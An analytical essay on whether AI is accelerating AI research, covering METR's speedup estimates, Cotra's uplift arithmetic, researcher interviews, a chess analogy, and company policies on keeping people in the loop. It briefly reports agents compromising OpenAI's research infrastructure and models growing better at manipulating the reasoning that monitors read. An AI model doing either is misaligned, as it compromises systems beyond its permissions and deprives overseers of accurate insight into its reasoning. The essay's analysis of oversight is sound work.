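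The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing other assumptions, such as the spread of task difficulty, moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust the estimate of 1.9 more. The published evidence doesn't show which is right.

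News reports often dropped these qualifications. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured how quickly scores rise on tasks with clear answers. It did not find that a new model takes half as long to build, and it was unsure how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

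METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thought that other factors had played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. Readers can't check METR's reasons for the 80 per cent because Anthropic redacted them, along with other evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

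METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year is equally hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Even if the finding is correct, human review or scarce chips could cancel most of the benefit of faster coding while still allowing some acceleration.

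Small differences around a factor of two matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. In August, the company wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

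### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Sceptics had already questioned the jump in scores when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal tests, which would inflate its scores on them relative to independent tests. The technologist and writer Ramez Naam therefore used Claude to rescale the model's score against public figures, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes. The same analysis suggests that Mythos Preview may have benefited from an unusually large amount of computing power. If so, progress could return to a slower pace with later models.

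The later evidence weakens both objections. Inflated scores make progress look like it's accelerating only if the inflation grows over time, since adding the same number of points to every model's score doesn't change how fast scores rise. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It also had scores for newer, unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could still be read as showing one big step at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

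A slow starting period is harder to dismiss as a source of error. Anthropic seems to have made relatively little progress for a while before late 2025, so any later recovery would look like an acceleration. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to those reasoning models. A new training method can therefore roughly double the rate of progress by itself, so the doubling at Anthropic is evidence of a feedback loop only if METR is right about its cause.

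Better measurements may be hard to get, because models are approaching the top scores on many tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning and doesn't depend on a fixed set of test questions. OpenAI published its loss over time in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, including much of their skill at writing code and solving scientific problems.

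### From twice the progress to ten times the uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

**Better algorithms are only one source of progress.** Cotra treats capability as effective compute, so growth in training computation counts as progress too. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let $S$ be the speed of overall progress compared with before, and $w$ the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Algorithms then have to improve

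$$m = 1 + \frac{S-1}{w}$$

times as fast. For $S = 2$, this gives 2.5 if algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much of it AI caused.

**Researchers need computers for experiments.** Cotra assumes that labour and computing matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Research effort then grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes an uplift of 4 to 9. The answer depends heavily on that elasticity, for which Whitfill and Wu found no reliable value. Using their formula with equal weights gives:

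| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Uplift needed for three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 26 |

**Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner.** Hiring and new computers offset diminishing returns at the old pace, but they aren't growing fast enough to do so at the new one. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra judges, without a precise calculation, that the uplift may have to be around 10 after several months of faster progress.

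To see how strong this last effect can be, suppose research effort had to double every year to sustain the old pace. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, effort has to double 2.5 times a year. Staff and computers still supply one doubling, so AI has to supply the other 1.5. Because effort grows with the square root of labour, each doubling of effort takes two doublings of the uplift, so the uplift has to double three times a year. An uplift of 6 would have to reach 10 after three months and 48 after a year.

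The result depends as much on the starting estimate as on the steps that follow. The next table applies the first two steps to METR's different estimates, assuming that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase and that algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. It leaves out the third step, which would raise every figure.

| Rate of progress compared with before | Source of the rate | Uplift implied |
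|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest alternative analysis | about 1.3 |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 1.9 times | Main estimate | 4.3 to 6 |
| 2.9 times | Highest alternative analysis | 11 to 16 |

Anthropic's index alone is therefore compatible with both almost no uplift and a very large one. Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in emoji polls. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people in its 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them. Kwa's estimate for the spring is much lower, at 2.5. Both 10 and 2.5 could be right if uplift quadrupled within about half a year, or if AI already helped a great deal with work other than coding. The Rundown AI reports that the share of Anthropic's research work led by AI rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. A large increase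 in uplift is therefore plausible, though perhaps not a fourfold one.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks this would help much more than having ten times as many colleagues, and she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

The same numbers also imply that other limits absorb most of the gain. Researchers would work ten times as fast, but the models they build would improve only twice as fast. The rest of the gain is lost because researchers have to wait for experiments, problems get harder, and progress also depends on training computation, which faster thinking doesn't increase. By the first two steps of the chain, progress at four times the old pace would take an uplift of 30 to 49, before accounting for the easy discoveries used up along the way.

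However, Cotra's figure of 10 isn't independent evidence of how much of the uplift is lost to these limits, because she assumed a large loss to derive it. If labour can replace experiments more easily than she assumes, both the uplift and the loss are smaller. A stronger test is whether the pace lasts. If diminishing returns are as steep as in the illustration, progress would slow within months once the uplift stopped rising. If progress stays at twice its old rate through 2027 without faster growth in staff or computing power, either the uplift is still rising quickly or new discoveries are easier to make than the chain assumes.

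## Whether people will stay in the loop

Human limits slow the loop only when the next round of improvement has to wait for a person. People could therefore drop out of the loop while still working at the company. If agents started each new training run themselves and sent the staff a report, the staff might have more to read than ever, but their reading speed would no longer affect the pace.

### The argument for removing people

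Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote a professor's prediction about AI that can run whole research cycles. At that stage, the professor said, people will become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". The prediction rests on four premises:

1. As machines get faster, people become the slowest step.
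2. Machines can do that step well enough.
3. A company gains by removing people from it.
4. Nothing prevents the company from doing so.

People may not be the slowest step. When experiments are already waiting for chips, letting agents approve them saves no time. Computing power came up as a possible constraint in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews. Chips could remain the main constraint for years if experiments' need for them grows as fast as the supply. Otherwise, human approval will probably become the slowest step eventually, because chips get more plentiful every year and people don't read any faster.

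Machines may also do badly at the work people still do, especially setting direction. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two researchers thought that generating ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard.

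However, machines don't have to match people to replace them. Suppose each turn of a loop includes a human decision, takes 30 days and improves the system by 20 per cent. If agents make the decision instead, a turn takes only ten days, so three turns of 6.3 per cent each produce the same improvement in 30 days. A company that cares only about speed could therefore switch to agents even though each turn would achieve less than a third as much.

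Removing people may not benefit a company if it leads to serious failures. Suppose each turn of the loop run by agents brings a 10 per cent gain, or 33 per cent in 30 days, but some turns end in a failure that stops all work for another 60 days. The advantage over the loop with people disappears if this happens in about 9.5 per cent of turns. Above that rate, keeping people is faster if they would have prevented the failures. But this calculation includes only the company's own losses. If a failure would mainly harm others, the company has less reason to keep people, unless the law makes it pay for the harm.

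Companies also need some way to notice failures. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back progress more and more. OpenAI has monitored its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any. This is a good reason not to let agents run unsupervised, but a weaker reason to expect human supervisors to help, since they depend on the same written reasoning.

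The claim that nothing prevents removing people from the loop is a guess about decisions that companies and governments haven't made yet. A company could require human approval of every new system, and a government could require all companies to do the same. The usual reply is that a company with such a rule will fall behind a company without one.

### How chess engines outgrew their partners

Chess players have already faced the question of whether people will stay in the loop. World champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played another grandmaster in a match where both could consult a chess engine, a program that finds and evaluates moves. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines.

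Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament in 2005 against grandmasters who also had engines. As they describe in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they ran several engines on three ordinary computers. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, analysed each separately and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of games. In the decisive game, they rejected the move that almost every engine rated highest because another did more to disrupt their opponent's plan.

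Even then, adding a person helped by one measure but not by another. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, to compare 850 performances by freestyle players between 2005 and 2008 with almost as many by engines playing alone. Freestyle players gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But in a ranking by average size of error, they did slightly worse than the engines.

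By 2017, an engine playing alone could win a freestyle chess tournament, and the best team that included a person came third. People remained useful longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a win from 2017 that began with a move he had prepared long before the game. Engines had underrated the move because at first it seemed to lose a piece.

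Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had twelve more wins than losses. Edwards blames the narrower margin on engines that use neural networks, and reports that strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

Every player in a correspondence chess tournament has an engine, and two players who make no mistakes will probably draw, so a tournament full of draws may hide a small human contribution. In *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on LessWrong, a former competitive player argues that people still help, for example by finding an error in an opening book and steering an opponent into it. The same player concedes that this takes a lot of time, which matters little in correspondence chess but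 a lot in a race to build better AI.

People remained useful to chess engines for years after the engines could beat them. AI researchers may likewise remain useful after AI systems surpass them, and this period should last longer than it did in chess because research differs in some ways. An engine can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear result, but nobody can score a research programme that way. Someone also has to decide what an AI system is for, whereas the rules of chess define the goal.

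Time pressure could also end the partnership sooner. In chess, both sides get the same amount of time, so a careful partner doesn't put a team at a disadvantage as long as the team stays within the limit. An AI company that waits for its people may lose to one that doesn't. But mistakes can also do more lasting harm in AI development, because a bad change to one system can carry over into its successors, whereas a bad chess move spoils only one game. That is a reason to keep people even after they stop improving the average result, provided they can still catch the worst mistakes.

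### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up the work of people who still check everything, then handles parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle.

A scientist at a leading AI company expected human time to stop limiting progress once models could evaluate their own answers. That seems less likely where it takes years to find out whether a choice was right. Many of the researchers also expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use. If so, outsiders might not notice when human time stopped limiting progress.

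Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed more about speed. In 16 interviews, people raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

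Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out wrong, and that academics risk their reputations by discussing an intelligence explosion. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

The researchers also disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. One said that more concrete limits have less to do with the underlying danger. Another called checking compliance "a nightmare". Almost all favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, though reporting alone wouldn't keep people in the loop.

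These numbers don't represent researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews were also held before agents took over much of the programming at leading companies. The interviews are most useful as a collection of reasons, and they show that even people who expect full automation disagree about what could stop it.

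### Three futures for the loop

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three ways the coming years might go, and different limits apply in each:

| Future | What people do | What limits progress |
|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | Much of what they do in 2026 | Judgment that larger models fail to acquire, or shortages of energy and chips |
| People keep the direction | Set research directions and judge results | The speed of human choice and review |
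| Full recursive self-improvement | Oversee and verify the machines' work | Computing power and the discovery of more efficient algorithms |

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving. The possible causes it mentions include slow chip production, slow expansion of power grids and a sudden loss of supply. In those cases, removing people from the loop wouldn't help much. If the cause is that models never acquire good judgment, people could provide it while machines do the rest, much like the future in which people keep setting the direction.

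Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards a future in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, people could do at most 1 per cent of the original work for a speedup of 100 times, and at most 0.1 per cent for 1,000 times. Setting direction probably takes more than that, so the company would have to automate some of it as well, or find that extra machine work can partly replace it.

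With full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it better. That is true only if machines build the next system while people are still studying the current one. If the next system has to wait for human approval, each cycle takes at least as long as the review. Anthropic also gives a reason to wait, which is that rare faults in a model's behaviour could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors.

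### Keeping people in by choice

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, argue that companies should build AI that can do research with people at every stage, from choosing a problem to analysing what went wrong, instead of trying to remove people. They propose testing models for this kind of teamwork and training them to get better at it, as companies did with programming. People would also become more capable by learning from the process.

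Weston and Foerster claim that collaboration between people and AI is the fastest route to superintelligence as well as the safest, because the two are good at different things and AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself without help. They point out that past breakthroughs needed new data and new methods together. For example, image recognition took off with the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet model. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before finding such combinations, and a good AI collaborator should help them find the next one sooner.

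They argue that involving people in every step is safer because it gives people more chances to correct the course. A system that works alone might pursue a badly specified version of "solving AI" that leaves out what people need.

Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares the two approaches. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas and the process to end in a system that can improve itself. Their claim about speed will stop being true once people no longer add enough to make up for the time they take, because the loop will then run faster without them. The proposal might bring that moment closer, since a model that learns to choose problems with people is also learning a skill it would need to work without them.

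The claim about safety depends on people having time to understand what they approve. If a turn of the loop takes a month, a team can study the results for a few days, but if it takes a day, the team has to approve results it hasn't understood or make the machines wait. Better explanations from AI would shorten the wait but not remove it. Once the loop is fast enough, a company has to choose between the speed and the safety that Weston and Foerster hope to combine.

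Competition makes that choice harder as machines get faster. A rule that adds one day to a 30-day cycle slows progress by about 3 per cent, which a leading company might accept. If the cycle could otherwise take one day, the same rule halves the pace.

The companies describe this pressure. Pachocki wants people to remain part of the improvement process and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But he says OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) finds Pachocki's argument circular, since his best reason for building smarter models quickly is to defend against other smart models. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing them of "gambling with our lives".

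Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but such an agreement would be hard to check because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic's argument about the lead is a strong objection to one company giving up most of its speed, but a weaker objection to a rule that slows a company by a few per cent, or to one that applies to every company.

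### What happened when OpenAI restricted itself

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI accepted a considerable delay for safety. On 20 July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed the blocked research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

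OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People can stop the work, but it continues without their approval unless an alarm goes off. This takes much less time than approving every step, but it depends heavily on the monitor detecting the problem.

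On 7 August, early evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have dangerous cyberattack abilities, and OpenAI moved work on it into more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent that week, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall.

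These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much computing power as the Astra class. Setting Astra's starting amount at 100 gives the following picture:

| Models | Before the restriction | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 100 | 41 |
| All others | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The restriction clearly worked on the models it covered, yet total use fell by only about 2 per cent. It is harder to tell how much the restriction slowed the loop, because OpenAI's figures cover only one week of reinforcement-learning work and measure where chips went rather than what researchers achieved. Experiments on other models can also produce methods that later improve a restricted model. Any delay was short, because Kahn reports that OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra by early September.

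Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the security failures had changed how AI companies think about scaling safely. But Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's restraint therefore shows a company will sometimes accept a limit while a competitor carries on. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so for years, or without a security failure to prompt it.

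OpenAI's restrictions also weren't designed to keep people in every turn of the loop. A rule meant to do that would have to apply at a point researchers can't avoid by switching models. For example, a company could require people to approve each new system before it starts helping to build the next one. Researchers could still use their chips for other experiments while they waited, but the results would reach the next generation only as fast as people gave approval.
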